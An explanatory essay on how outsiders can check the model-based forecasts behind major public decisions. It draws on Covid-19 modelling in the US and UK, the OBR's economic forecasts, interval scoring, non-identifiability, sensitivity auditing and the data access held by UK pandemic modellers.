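# Data access and the outside checking of forecasts that guide major decisions

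## How forecasts are built and checked

Governments and public agencies base some of their largest decisions on forecasts, such as how many people an epidemic will kill, how fast an economy will grow, or what a country's energy system will look like in thirty years. Most of these forecasts come from computer models that a small group of specialists builds and runs. People outside the group usually see the forecast but may not see the data, program and assumptions that produced it. How well they can check the forecast depends on which of these they can get.

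On 31 March 2020, the White House coronavirus task force presented a forecast with unusually little explanation. It projected 1.5 to 2.2 million American deaths if nobody did anything to stop the virus, and 100,000 to 240,000 with measures such as social distancing. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Experts, Trump's advisers doubt White House's 240,000 coronavirus deaths estimate* (2020), officials said the smaller figure had persuaded President Trump to extend national restrictions by 30 days. The task force did not explain how it had reached that figure, release the data behind it or state what period it covered. Jeffrey Shaman, a Columbia University epidemiologist whose models the White House had cited, said his own projections did not extend far enough ahead to support the figure. NPR reporters, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2020), also got no details of the task force's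 calculation and turned to two researchers behind a different model with similar results.

An outside expert therefore had only one slide from which to judge the forecast. An outside expert here is someone competent to judge a forecast who neither made it nor belongs to the group advising on it.

Growth rates raise the same difficulty, though less obviously. In November 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's independent official forecaster, lowered its forecast for productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points. That change alone could have cut government revenue by about £16 billion in 2029-30, according to the BBC's *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year* (2025). The OBR's *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing* (2026) showed the government still meeting its main fiscal target, but by a margin that was small compared with the risks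 around the forecast. An economist who thinks the OBR is slightly too optimistic about productivity has good reason to ask how it arrived at its figure. Unlike the White House task force, the OBR publishes a fair part of the answer.

### What goes into a model-based forecast

Forecasts are built from input data, the observations that modellers start from or fit their model to. For an epidemic, these are counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. The most detailed form is a line list, a table with one row for each case, which health authorities usually keep confidential. Input data always describe the past, and in spring 2020 the American counts lagged two to three weeks behind the spread of the coronavirus.

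Modellers then need parameters, fixed numbers such as the share of infected people who die, and they often take these from other people's studies. In February 2020 British modellers estimated the severity of Covid-19 partly from the outbreak on the Diamond Princess cruise ship and applied the estimates to the UK, according to *Chapter 5* of the UK's Technical Report on the pandemic. The economist William Nordhaus has compared DICE, his model of climate and the economy, to an iceberg, with a few equations visible and the hundreds of studies that inform them below the surface.

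Code turns the data and parameters into results. A written description of a model is no substitute for it, because programmers settle many details that never reach the paper. They also make mistakes, typically one to ten per thousand lines by an estimate that DeCarolis, Hunter and Sreepathi (2020), in *The Case for Repeatable Analysis with Energy Economy Optimization Models*, cite. (Their paper first appeared in 2012, and its survey of models dates from then.)

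No dataset contains next year's policy or behaviour, so somebody has to assume them. In the UK's pandemic work, officials gave modellers some assumptions, such as the speed of the vaccine rollout, and left others to the modellers' judgement, such as the effectiveness of vaccines before real-world data existed. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), whose model influenced the White House figure, assumed that every US state would quickly impose stay-at-home orders and keep them until summer, although Alabama and Missouri had not imposed any at the time. The OBR takes the government's current stated policy as given and does not judge whether it is likely to change. Some assumptions are partly ethical. Models that weigh the cost of climate policy against later benefits need a discount rate, a percentage used to reduce the value of future costs and benefits. DeCarolis and colleagues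 point out that this one number can reflect both how much society cares about later generations and how optimistic it is about technology.

Forecasts also depend heavily on expert judgement, as the OBR's *Forecast methodology* shows. Staff first draft an economic forecast without any new policies. The tax authority, the Department for Work and Pensions and other departments use its figures for wages, profits, consumer spending, unemployment and inflation to forecast each tax and each stream of spending. The OBR adds these up, repeats the cycle up to twice more with fresh data and revised judgements, and then includes the Chancellor's chosen measures. Throughout, its Budget Responsibility Committee decides which models and assumptions to use and how to interpret recent data. According to the OBR, two forecasters using the same model could produce very different forecasts because their judgements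 differ.

The published result comes last, and it may be anything from a single range to several hundred pages.

### Forecast, projection and scenario

Officials and journalists use "forecast", "projection" and "scenario" almost interchangeably, which causes confusion when anyone tries to check one. A forecast states what its maker expects to happen, so anyone can later score it against the outcome. A projection extends current trends, assuming that policy and behaviour do not change. A scenario is a model run that shows what would follow if certain stated assumptions held, and its maker does not claim that they will.

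The distinction between projections and scenarios follows the practice of SPI-M-O, the group of mostly academic modellers that advised the UK government's scientific committee during the pandemic. Its projections, as *Chapter 5* describes them, ran a few weeks ahead. In autumn 2020 they showed that daily hospital admissions in England could match or surpass the spring peak if nothing changed. When the government was about to relax a rule, the modellers made medium-term scenarios. They assumed several values of R, the average number of people each infected person infects, from the date of the change, and modelled the epidemic under each. They could then see from later data which curve the epidemic was broadly following. Full scenarios reached weeks or months ahead and rested on many more assumptions about vaccines, policy and behaviour. *Chapter 5* includes "modelling is not forecasting" among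 its closing lessons, though according to the chapter, decision-makers, the press and the public found this hard to grasp.

Modellers can fairly say that their scenarios are conditional, but that is a less satisfying answer for someone who wants to know whether the advice was any good. A minister who picks one policy over another because of two scenarios is relying on the difference between them being roughly right. That difference is a claim about the world, even if a conditional one, and events may never test it. Imperial College London's figure of up to 2.2 million American deaths assumed that the country took no action. Officials said the figure convinced Trump to take the virus more seriously, and action followed, so nobody will observe the outcome it described.

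A document's label does not reliably show whether it contains a forecast, a projection or a scenario. The White House called its estimate of 100,000 to 240,000 deaths a projection, but the range depended on distancing measures, so it was a scenario. The OBR's forecasts are conditional on the government doing what it has said it will do.

### Four checks and the access each one needs

An outcome check compares a forecast with what later happened. It needs no access beyond the published forecast, which has to state what quantity it covers, over what period and on what conditions. Checking a range or a probability also requires a scoring formula. The White House range did not state its period. Imperial's worst case covered a couple of years and the IHME's early estimate ran only through the summer, so the same death toll could have confirmed one reading of the slide and contradicted another.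 UK law requires the OBR to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year, and its latest assessment is the *Forecast evaluation report June 2026* (2026).

Checking a long-range model against outcomes is close to useless. DeCarolis and colleagues apply four conditions that a model must meet before anyone can validate it against reality: observers can measure the situation being modeled, its causal structure stays constant over time, it does not shift with factors the model leaves out, and there are ample data for testing predictions. Energy-economy models meet only the last. Checking a thirty-year energy plan against outcomes would take thirty years, and the result would come too late to improve the plan.

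A rerun means running the original code on the original data to check whether it produces the published numbers. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, calls this computational reproducibility and reserves "replicability" for studies that address the same question with new data. A rerun needs the data, the code with its parameter values, and details of the computing environment, such as software library versions. The results need not match to the last digit, because calculations run on many processors at once can differ slightly each time. Code alone is rarely enough. Anyone can download the OBR's macroeconomic model, whose latest version dates from October 2025, but the OBR adds its judgements separately and tells users to supply their own assumptions, so the output is the user's forecast rather than the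 OBR's.

In a re-fit, an outsider tests whether the conclusion survives a different approach, either by fitting the model again with changed assumptions or by fitting another model to the same data. This usually requires the input data, and for a complicated model the code as well, since few outsiders will rebuild one from scratch. Jason Furman's *What If?* does something close to a re-fit with FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's large model of the American economy. Furman, an economist, runs the model through seven alternative histories, including a smaller stimulus in 2021 and no tariff increases in 2025 and 2026. He changes the events but keeps the model's estimated relationships, and he warns that other models would produce different results.

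Inspecting the input data means checking the observations for gaps, duplicates, implausible values and definitions that do not match how the modeller uses the data. A reader who has only totals can do some of this by comparing them with another source or looking for sudden jumps. But errors in individual records, such as deaths entered under the wrong date, may not be visible in the totals.

| Check | Results only | Results and code | Code and summary data | Everything, including individual records and judgements |
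|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | Yes, if the quantity, period and conditions are clear | Yes | Yes | Yes, and easier to tell a bad assumption from a bad model |
| Rerun | No | Only if the data are public elsewhere | Yes, if the model uses only summary data and no unpublished judgements | Yes |
| Re-fit | Rough, with a simple model and published figures | Can vary assumptions, cannot fit to the data | Yes, for models that work from totals | Yes |
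| Inspection of the input data | No | No, though the code shows what data the model expects | Partial | Yes |

The middle columns may be rarer in practice than the table suggests. DeCarolis and colleagues looked at twelve well-known energy-economy models and counted code or data as public only if anyone could download them without asking. Both were public for three of the models, and neither was public for the other nine.

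### Regenerating the numbers and getting them right

A successful rerun shows that the published numbers follow from the data and the code, but not that they are correct. As the National Academies point out in a footnote, a second researcher who runs the same code will reproduce any mistake in it. Anyone can run FRB/US, for example, but Furman notes that it failed to predict the inflation of 2021 and 2022 because inflation in the model barely responds to economic activity. Everyone who runs it with the same inputs will get the same weak response.

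*The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the UK civil service manual on assuring analysis, similarly separates verification, which checks that the analysis is free of errors and meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it suits the purpose it is used for. Rerunning a forecast is only part of verification, because a program can run perfectly and still depart from its specification. A rerun is mostly useful indirectly, because anyone who has the materials for it can also read the code, find mistakes and change the assumptions. DeCarolis and colleagues argue that without these materials, outsiders cannot detect a bug, a value judgement that drives the result or a parameter on which the whole result depends.

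Sensitivity analysis is the standard way to look for such parameters. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) quotes Saltelli's definition of it as the study of how the uncertainty in a model's output divides up among its inputs. The simplest and most common method is to change one input at a time and hold the rest fixed. The OBR's £16 billion figure is of this type, since it gives the effect of lower productivity growth "in isolation". *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025) varied each input of an energy model across its whole range, kept the others at baseline or midpoint values, and ranked the inputs by how much the outputs changed. This method misses interactions between inputs. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of models for valuing investments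 under uncertainty, uses the example of quantity times price. If a firm sells 100 units at £10, doubling either the price or the quantity adds £1,000, but doubling both adds £3,000, and no one-at-a-time test would reveal the extra £1,000. Global methods detect it because they vary all the inputs together. The energy study used a method between the two, repeating its one-at-a-time test with different fixed values. Outsiders can run any of these tests if they have the code, but if they have only the results, they have to rely on the tests the modellers chose to report.

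### Withheld data and missing data

When outsiders cannot get the data behind a forecast, the data may not exist or somebody may be withholding them, and people often confuse the two situations. The reasons for withholding vary. The task force cited the modellers' confidentiality when it did not release the models. The National Academies list licences, privacy law and commercial ownership. The Government Analysis Function lets departments leave a model off their public registers for reasons that include national security, commercial interests, policy still under development, and the risk that people might change their behaviour if they knew about the model. DeCarolis and colleagues also suspect more personal motives, such as unease about strangers reading one's code and about having to answer their questions.

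At other times nobody has the data. When the Omicron variant appeared in South Africa in November 2021, no one could tell whether its apparent mildness there would carry over to the UK, whose population was older and had a different history of infection and vaccination. Modellers then use an assumption or surrogate data, meaning measurements of something related, such as the Diamond Princess figures used for the UK. Publishing all the modellers' files would not have supplied the missing data.

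Access helps when data are withheld, but when data are missing, outsiders need to know what the modellers used instead. The most useful document then is an assumptions log of the kind that the AQuA Book describes, which records each assumption, its effect and reliability, who made it, when and why, and who signed it off. Forecasters can record their judgements in much the same way. The OBR's *Forecasting productivity* (2025), published with the November 2025 forecast, explains how the OBR approaches productivity growth and gives alternative scenarios beside the central one, so an economist who disagrees with the 0.3-point cut can at least argue with the reasoning.

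Many large databases that economists use grow continuously, so the same query returns a different dataset a year later. Researchers who clean the same extract differently also end up with different data. Unless the original team saved the exact dataset it used, a second researcher cannot rerun the analysis, even with full access to the database.

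## What published results alone can reveal

Even when outsiders cannot rerun a forecast, they can wait and check it against what happened. How much they learn depends mostly on how the forecaster stated it and how many similar forecasts exist for comparison.

### Scoring a range

Readers can check a forecast of a single number by subtracting it from the outcome, but most epidemic forecasters now give ranges with probabilities attached. A 90% interval of 800 to 1,200 deaths means that the forecaster sees a 5% chance of fewer than 800 deaths and a 5% chance of more than 1,200. Counting how often the outcome lands inside the range is not enough to judge such forecasts, because a forecaster can raise that count by widening the range.

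Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe the standard remedy, the interval score. It is the width of the interval plus a penalty for missing. Write l and u for the lower and upper ends, y for the outcome, and α for the probability that the forecaster leaves outside the interval (0.1 for a 90% interval). Then:

- if y falls inside the interval, the score is (u − l)
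- if y falls below it, the score is (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y)
- if y falls above it, the score is (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u)

Lower scores are better. If 200 people die, a forecaster who predicted 800 to 1,200 deaths scores 400 for the width of the interval plus 20 × 600 for missing by 600 deaths, for a total of 12,400. A more cautious forecaster who predicted 100 to 1,500 scores 1,400. If 1,000 people had died instead, the narrow interval would have scored 400 and the wide one 1,400.

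The multiplier 2/α gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Lowering the bottom of a 90% interval by one death always adds a point for width, but it removes 20 penalty points if the outcome falls below the interval. This improves the expected score only while the forecaster thinks the chance of such an outcome is more than one in twenty, so the best strategy is to put the bottom at the forecaster's own 5% point. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

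Forecasters usually publish several intervals at once, and the weighted interval score combines them. It multiplies each interval's score by α/2, adds half the distance between the outcome and the forecaster's median, and divides the total by the number of intervals plus a half. With this weighting, each death by which the outcome falls outside an interval adds one point to the total, whatever the interval's level. The score is therefore measured in deaths, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the distance between the forecast and the outcome. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, calls it the field's de facto standard.

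Because the score is a sum, an outsider can also see why a forecast did badly. Bracher and colleagues needed only the forecasts and the flu figures to compare two statistical models that forecast American flu activity one week ahead in 2016-17. The models were off by 0.25 and 0.35 percentage points on average, after allowing for their stated uncertainty. Their intervals were about equally wide, but the weaker model scored worse because more of the outcomes fell outside its intervals. The better model's 80% intervals were too wide, since they contained every outcome.

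The choice of score can change which forecast ranks higher. Bracher and colleagues imagine two forecasts of how many hospital beds a city will need, one centred on 60 and the other, somewhat narrower, on 80. The city turns out to need 190. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome, and it ranks the forecast of 60 slightly higher because its wider spread gave 190 a little more probability. The weighted interval score, where lower is better, ranks the forecast of 80 higher (87.8 against 103.9) because it was closer. A hospital manager would probably also prefer the forecast of 80, although both would have left the hospital badly short of beds.

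### What a score cannot settle

A forecast can't be scored until after the decision it guides, so nobody could have scored the White House range when President Trump acted on it. Beforehand, a decision-maker can check the forecaster's record on earlier forecasts, if there is one.

A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether a forecaster is overconfident. A well-calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals miss the outcome 10% of the time, while an overconfident forecaster's might miss 30% of the time. The well-calibrated forecaster is then only about 1.3 times as likely to hit, and the overconfident one is three times as likely to miss. The difference is easier to see over twenty independent forecasts, where the well-calibrated forecaster should miss about twice and the overconfident one about six times.

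Bracher and colleagues similarly note that when forecasts cover all the American states and territories, the outcome will fall outside even a perfect model's 98% interval in about one place every week. A critic who points to that one miss has therefore not shown that the model is flawed. Averaging over many places helps, but less than the number of places suggests, because an unexpected wave hits many states at once and fifty misses in the same week may come from one mistake.

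Scenarios are even harder to check. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (Howerton and Lessler, 2025) gives the example of an airline that projects its earnings if travel grows by 2% and if it grows by 5%. Travel then grows by 3%, and the airline has no projection for that case. Any gap between a scenario's projected earnings and the actual earnings could come from the difference in travel growth, an error in the model, or both.

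The two errors can also cancel out. Suppose modellers publish a scenario in which 80% of older people accept a vaccine and 10,000 people go into hospital. Only 70% accept it, and 10,000 people go into hospital, so the scenario looks accurate. But if 80% had accepted it, only 6,000 people would have gone into hospital. The model overestimated admissions by 4,000, and the low uptake hid the error. Nobody can observe what would have happened at 80% uptake, so nobody can score the scenario directly.

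Howerton and Lessler tested three ways round this on simulated epidemics in 50 places, where they knew the true answer:

- Score only the scenarios that turned out close to reality. This needs no access to the model, but its results were systematically biased, because "close" still left some of the scenario's error mixed up with the model's.
- Run each model again with the conditions that actually occurred, measure its error in each place, and use the differences between places to estimate its error under the scenario's assumptions. This recovered the true spread of errors in 14 of 20 comparisons. It requires a working copy of the model, and somebody who will run it without using what they have learned since.
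- Leave the model alone and use observations from places with different vaccine uptake to estimate what would have happened under the scenario's assumptions. This worked in 10 of 20 comparisons.

They generally prefer the last method when a good statistical model of the observations is possible. Both better methods need many places that differ from one another, which a single national decision does not provide. The test conditions were also favorable, with perfect measurements and models that were roughly right about how the epidemic worked.

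In practice there may be little to score. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub collected scenarios from several independent teams and published 14 rounds of them between February 2021 and November 2022. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) judged only 31% of the scenario-weeks close enough to reality to evaluate. In half of the rounds, a new dominant variant invalidated the scenarios' assumptions. The weeks they could evaluate were still informative. The typical model's 95% intervals contained the outcome only about 40% of the time, and combining the teams' results raised this to about 80%. Scenarios that did not quite match events may explain some of the shortfall, but probably not most of it.

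### Two models that fit the same deaths

A model's fit to past data is weaker evidence of its forecasting ability than it looks. People often rely on it anyway, because a minister who has to act now cannot wait to see whether the forecasts come true.

In model A of an epidemic, 20,000 people are infected each day and 1% of them die. In model B of the same epidemic, 40,000 are infected each day and 0.5% die. Ignoring the delay between infection and death, both models give 200 deaths a day. They also show the same early growth, because while almost everyone can still catch the disease, the growth rate depends on how quickly infected people pass it on and recover, and hardly at all on how many there are.

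If nobody intervenes and 60% of a population of 56 million, roughly England's, eventually catch the disease, there will be 33.6 million infections. Model A gives 336,000 deaths and model B gives 168,000.

The death counts do not show which model is right. The curves would eventually separate, because model B runs out of people to infect sooner, but too late to be useful. If deaths are doubling every five days, about 144,000 people have been infected so far in model A and 289,000 in model B, or 0.3% and 0.5% of the population. That difference is far too small to make one curve grow visibly more slowly than the other. Telling the models apart requires measuring infections, for example by testing a random sample of people.

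Modellers call this problem non-identifiability, when different parameter values fit the same data equally well. In March 2020 the real uncertainty was wider than in the example. Atkeson (2020), in *How Deadly is COVID-19?*, described a debate over whether the fatality rate was 1%, 0.1% or in between. An epidemic that started with many cases and a low fatality rate gave the same early deaths as one that started with few cases and a high rate, and effective restrictions made the two even harder to tell apart. According to the University of Oxford (2020), Gupta and colleagues found a similar problem with the share of people at risk of severe disease. Reported deaths fitted either a very small risk group with infections already widespread or a larger one with few infections. Atkeson called for large-scale random testing, and the Oxford team called for antibody tests.

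Here the infection data were missing rather than withheld, so the official modellers' files would have shown outsiders only which fatality rate the modellers had chosen and where they had got it. That would still have been useful, because a forecast fitted to deaths depends on the fatality rate its author assumes. *On Using SIR Models to Model Disease Scenarios for COVID-19* (Atkeson, 2020) therefore presents its forecasts as conditional on outside estimates of the fatality and recovery rates.

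Published results sometimes leave a question open that unpublished data could help answer. *Interpretability of Epidemiological Models* (2021) shows that a high fatality rate with a long delay before death produces the same counts of active cases, recoveries and deaths as a lower rate with a shorter delay. Medical studies or line lists can supply the delay. If the health authority keeps the line list confidential, its own modellers can narrow the range of possible fatality rates, but outsiders may not be able to.

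Gallo, Frasca and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models*, distinguish between models whose parameters cannot be recovered even from perfect data and models whose parameters can be recovered in theory but are too sensitive to small errors to be recovered reliably in practice. Their example of the second kind is a model in which some infected people never show symptoms and are not counted. When 86% of new infections were symptomless, changing the parameters by 30% in the direction hardest to detect barely moved the curves of known cases and recoveries but greatly changed the curve of hidden infections. They also proved that measuring one more quantity, or fixing one parameter from outside knowledge, never makes a model less identifiable.

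More case data may not help. Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, simulated a simple epidemic and asked how much an analyst could learn from case data at each stage. Increasing the number of observations before the peak from 10 to 40 added little information. The early growth rate was the easiest to learn, and the size and timing of the peak were also fairly clear by the time the peak arrived. The final size of the outbreak and the basic reproduction number (the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune) often stayed unclear.

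Non-identifiability does not spoil every forecast. *Reaction-diffusion spatial modeling of COVID-19* (2020) fitted a model to data from Andalusia and could not determine the transmission rates, but its predicted cases and deaths hardly changed across the values that fitted. Parameters whose errors offset each other can still give a good forecast of next week's deaths. Non-identifiability becomes a problem when someone uses the same model to compare policies. As Case and colleagues point out, epidemics that look alike early on can respond differently to a measure that acts on one particular mechanism, such as a treatment that speeds recovery. Modellers most often publish long-range scenarios to make such comparisons.

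### Sensitivity auditing

If a good fit cannot vouch for the assumptions, somebody has to examine the assumptions themselves. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, propose a procedure for this, which they call sensitivity auditing. Ordinary sensitivity analysis varies the inputs that the modellers have listed. An audit also covers what they left off the list, why they built the model, and who gets to question it. It has seven rules, which in plain words are:

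1. Check whether somebody is using the model to impress or confuse rather than to explain.
2. Hunt for assumptions, including those that the modellers have forgotten they made.
3. Look for uncertainty that somebody has played down to make the result look firm, or played up to block action.
4. Find the assumptions that drive the result before a critic does.
5. Aim for transparency.
6. Ask whether the model answers the right question.
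7. Concentrate on the result that matters for the decision, and vary all the assumptions together.

The paper's best example is a Dutch estimate that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year, out of about 110. A later team found 35 assumptions in the calculation, some of which the original report had not stated, and ranked them in a workshop that included experts from the institute that made the estimate. The top-ranked assumption was that power lines cause leukaemia at all. The ministry had asked the institute to assume this, but a reader who saw only "0.5 cases a year" would be unlikely to guess it. The most doubtful assumptions were in risk figures that the institute had taken from other researchers, so even someone with all of the institute's own code could have missed them.

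There are two arguments for transparency. The first comes from guidelines that the US Office of Management and Budget issued in 2002. They ask agencies to let third parties replicate their results with the same data and models, mainly so that the public can judge how far a result depends on the agency's choices. The second, which Saltelli and colleagues take from the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, is that a failed prediction does not by itself identify what went wrong. A model combines theory, measured inputs and a simplified picture of the system, and any of these could be at fault. Comparing a forecast with the outcome can show that the forecast was wrong, but repairing the model usually requires examining its parts.

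Saltelli and colleagues describe how critics saw a 2006 American proposal on risk assessment as an attempt to slow regulators down in the name of transparency, and how industry magnified uncertainty to resist a stricter limit on the toxic metal beryllium. They also admit that researchers have little incentive to reproduce anyone's model unless it is already controversial. A published model may therefore go unchecked, and the people most eager to check it may have a stake in the answer.

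### Testing a forecast from outside

Some people would say that outsiders don't need a forecast's data or code to judge it, because they can use public figures to see whether it beats its rivals.

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub is the best example of checking forecasts from published results alone. Starting in April 2020, it collected short-term forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and by May 2022 it held over 92 million predictions from 110 models (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022, *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*). The organisers stored no model code and did not restrict the data or methods that teams could use. They required a common format and a brief description of the method, and time stamps let anyone verify when a team had made its forecast public. They also added a simple baseline, which repeats the latest observed figure with a spread based on past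 weekly changes. If a team's forecasts cannot beat this baseline, outsiders can tell that there is a problem without seeing the model.

Because of these results, the organisers decided in September 2021 that case forecasts beyond one week and hospital forecasts beyond 14 days were too unreliable for the hub's main combined forecast, and in December the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped publicising the case forecasts. But a hub like this has to exist early to be much use. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse*, which describes shared software for such hubs, suggests that the Covid hub could have started sooner if the software had been available.

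Outsiders can also compare a result with another public figure. Saltelli and colleagues retell the case of a model that estimated 250,000 AIDS deaths in South Africa in 1999. That was two-thirds of the 375,000 deaths from all causes there that year, an implausible share. Later models gave 143,000 and then 92,000. The total number of deaths was enough to cast doubt on the first estimate, but not to produce a better one.

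This argument holds for short-range, frequent forecasts of something officials count. If a forecaster with secret data scores well week after week, an outsider has good reason to trust next week's figure without knowing how it was produced. The argument holds much less well for a one-off estimate, a thirty-year plan or a scenario that policy is meant to prevent, because there will be no series of outcomes to score. Most disagreement about these forecasts is about assumptions, and Saltelli and colleagues are right that outsiders need to see them. A later section considers whether private data actually improve forecasters' scores.

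Independent models are still useful in those cases because they can show that an official forecast is overconfident. An outsider who sees only model A's 336,000 deaths can fit model B to the public death counts and show that 168,000 is just as consistent with them. If the official modellers gave a narrow range around 336,000, that is a serious criticism, and it requires no confidential data. It does not show that model B is right. Ten more teams might all produce something near 336,000, but their agreement would be weak evidence for that figure if they had all taken the 1% fatality rate from the same study. To check this, outsiders need each team's fatality rate and its source, which would fit in a couple of lines of an assumptions log. They need the line list only if the dispute is about how somebody estimated the rate from individual cases.

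## Who had the data behind the UK's pandemic models

In March 2020 a few British university groups received confidential line lists of Covid-19 cases, while scientists outside the official advisory system had to work from public totals.

That system grew out of the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic in British livestock, when the government's chief scientific adviser assembled a panel of scientists at short notice. The panel's successor, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), advises COBR, the crisis meetings at the centre of government. During the pandemic, Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, chaired SAGE and invited its participants. SAGE's job was to advise on the science and leave policy to ministers.

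SAGE got most of its modelling through SPI-M-O. The group had fewer than 12 members in the 2009 flu pandemic, but its online meetings grew to more than 70 people during Covid. Graham Medley, the epidemiologist who chaired it, explains in *A consensus of evidence* that its main product was a consensus statement answering questions from officials. The academics supplied the content and civil servants did most of the writing. A member's own paper did not count as SPI-M-O's work unless the statement included it. Medley describes a "fence" between government and the academics that kept information from passing freely.

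### How the data reached the modellers

*Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), submitted to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, describes in detail who received which data. Ferguson led Imperial College London's Covid-19 team and belonged to both groups, so he had his own work to defend. But he submitted emails with officials as exhibits, and Vallance's separate evidence to MPs gives the same date for the first line list.

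Imperial began working on the virus on 13 January 2020. Its contract to receive data from Public Health England (PHE), the agency then responsible for disease surveillance, took effect on 5 March, more than seven weeks later. SPI-M-O's secretariat sent the contract to all the modelling groups at the same time. But according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The UK response to covid-19* (2021), Vallance said the groups had signed the relevant agreements by mid-February. The two accounts may refer to different documents, or one of them may be wrong.

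On 6 March PHE sent a line list to five groups: Imperial, the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), Lancaster, Cambridge and Manchester. It came by encrypted email, and later versions through a secure server. PHE had designed the list to describe the first few hundred cases in detail, so that modellers could estimate quantities such as the time from first symptoms to hospital. It contained 116 cases, although the UK had reported 164 by then. All but eight of the listed cases were travellers or their contacts.

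Four days later PHE launched a public dashboard showing cases and deaths by area, and began sending the modellers a second line list, which had nearly all the announced cases but fewer details about each. Modellers could use the first list, which was detailed but about three days behind, or the second, which was more complete but had many blanks. On 13 March the second list had 745 cases, with travel history for only 224. It did not show whether any of the cases reported since 9 March had gone to hospital.

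The blanks in the list mattered because the UK was mostly testing travellers, so it would mostly find infected travellers, however far the virus had spread among everyone else. The few cases found by routinely sampling patients in selected hospitals and GP surgeries were a better guide to that spread, but modellers could not reliably identify them.

The modelling groups received hospital counts last. Ferguson learned on the morning of 16 March that NHS England was collecting daily figures from every NHS trust, the organisations that run hospitals. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, approved sharing them with the SPI-M-O groups, and Imperial received its first file that day. Some other groups got access later. Ferguson did not know why, but suggested that NHS England may have been less worried about confidentiality with Imperial because his team had been working closely with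 its analysts all month. If so, access depended partly on existing working relationships. Vallance also told MPs that some groups could not get the NHS data at first, and that the early figures did not separate new admissions from possible readmissions.

Much of the delay seems to have come from overwork rather than secrecy. According to Ferguson, a handful of PHE staff prepared the case data, and by 13 March they were working more than 18 hours a day. He sent some of his team to help on 12 March, and the disorder they described alarmed him enough that he wrote to PHE's surveillance leads that evening.

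More data followed, some of it much later.

| Data | When modellers got it | What it let them estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Line list of deaths confirmed by a test | 18 March 2020 | Changes in the hospital death rate |
| Detailed records from a study of hospital patients | 26 March 2020 (Imperial) | Length of stay and the share of patients needing intensive care |
| Antibody tests on blood donors | Late April 2020 | How many people had been infected, and so the fatality rate |
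| Individual death registrations | May 2020 | Deaths without a test, including many in care homes |
| Vaccination records | January 2021 | How well vaccines worked |
| Complete hospital records linked to Covid cases | September 2021 | How severe each variant was |

PHE removed names but gave each person the same code in several datasets, so modellers could follow a case from a positive test to hospital admission or death. Ferguson calls this linking invaluable, especially when new variants appeared. Public totals cannot be linked this way, so outsiders were probably at a greater disadvantage by 2021 than in March 2020, when the confidential lists were poor.

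### The insiders' own shortage

SAGE's minutes for 13 March record a delay of five to seven days in the modellers' data and SAGE's conclusion that the UK had more cases than it had thought. Ferguson estimated that the epidemic was doubling about every four days. At that rate, the delay alone would have made the epidemic look about two and a half to three and a half times smaller than it was.

Missing cases were a bigger problem than late ones. The detailed line list for 11 March showed 16 people in hospital whose infections had no link to travel. Ferguson later calculated that if this figure had been right, and cases had doubled every three days, there would have been about 160 such patients by 21 March. NHS England counted 2,156. The line list had therefore missed more than 90% of hospital cases, which put the modellers about two weeks behind the real epidemic.

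The missing cases were absent from the data because nobody had tested those patients, not because anyone was withholding them. Ferguson doubts that the UK had a working surveillance system before 16 March. SAGE's minutes for 11 February record that all eight confirmed British cases had caught the virus abroad. Ferguson thought SAGE could learn nothing from this, since the testing rules required recent travel to a high-risk area. Anyone who knew the rules could have made the same objection without seeing the line list.

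The insiders also used a method open to anyone. Before SAGE met on 10 March, Ferguson and John Edmunds of LSHTM estimated the size of the epidemic from reported deaths. If 1% of infected people die, one death implies about 100 infections roughly two weeks earlier. They assumed the epidemic had grown tenfold since then, so they counted about 1,000 infections for each death. SAGE's minutes give a range of 5,000 to 10,000 cases on this basis. Ferguson now thinks that was far too low, because the UK had probably missed many early deaths. An outsider using the public death count would have made a similar underestimate.

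The shortage affected some results more than others. Imperial's Report 9, published on 16 March, compared policies that would slow the epidemic with policies that would reverse it. The report set the model's calendar by matching the 20 deaths reported in Great Britain by 14 March, which made the epidemic seem less advanced than it was. By 22 March, intensive care admissions had passed the highest threshold at which the report had considered bringing in strict measures. The error hardly affected the projections of total deaths in an uncontrolled epidemic, because that total does not depend on when the epidemic starts.

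### What outsiders could see

Besides the dashboard, Report 9 was the main modelling available to the public in March. Ferguson's team wrote it in four days as pressure grew to publish the modelling behind the government's plans. The government received it on 16 March and the public got it at 5pm that day, without the code. The Science and Technology Committee later noted that its readers could not tell what other evidence SAGE and ministers were considering.

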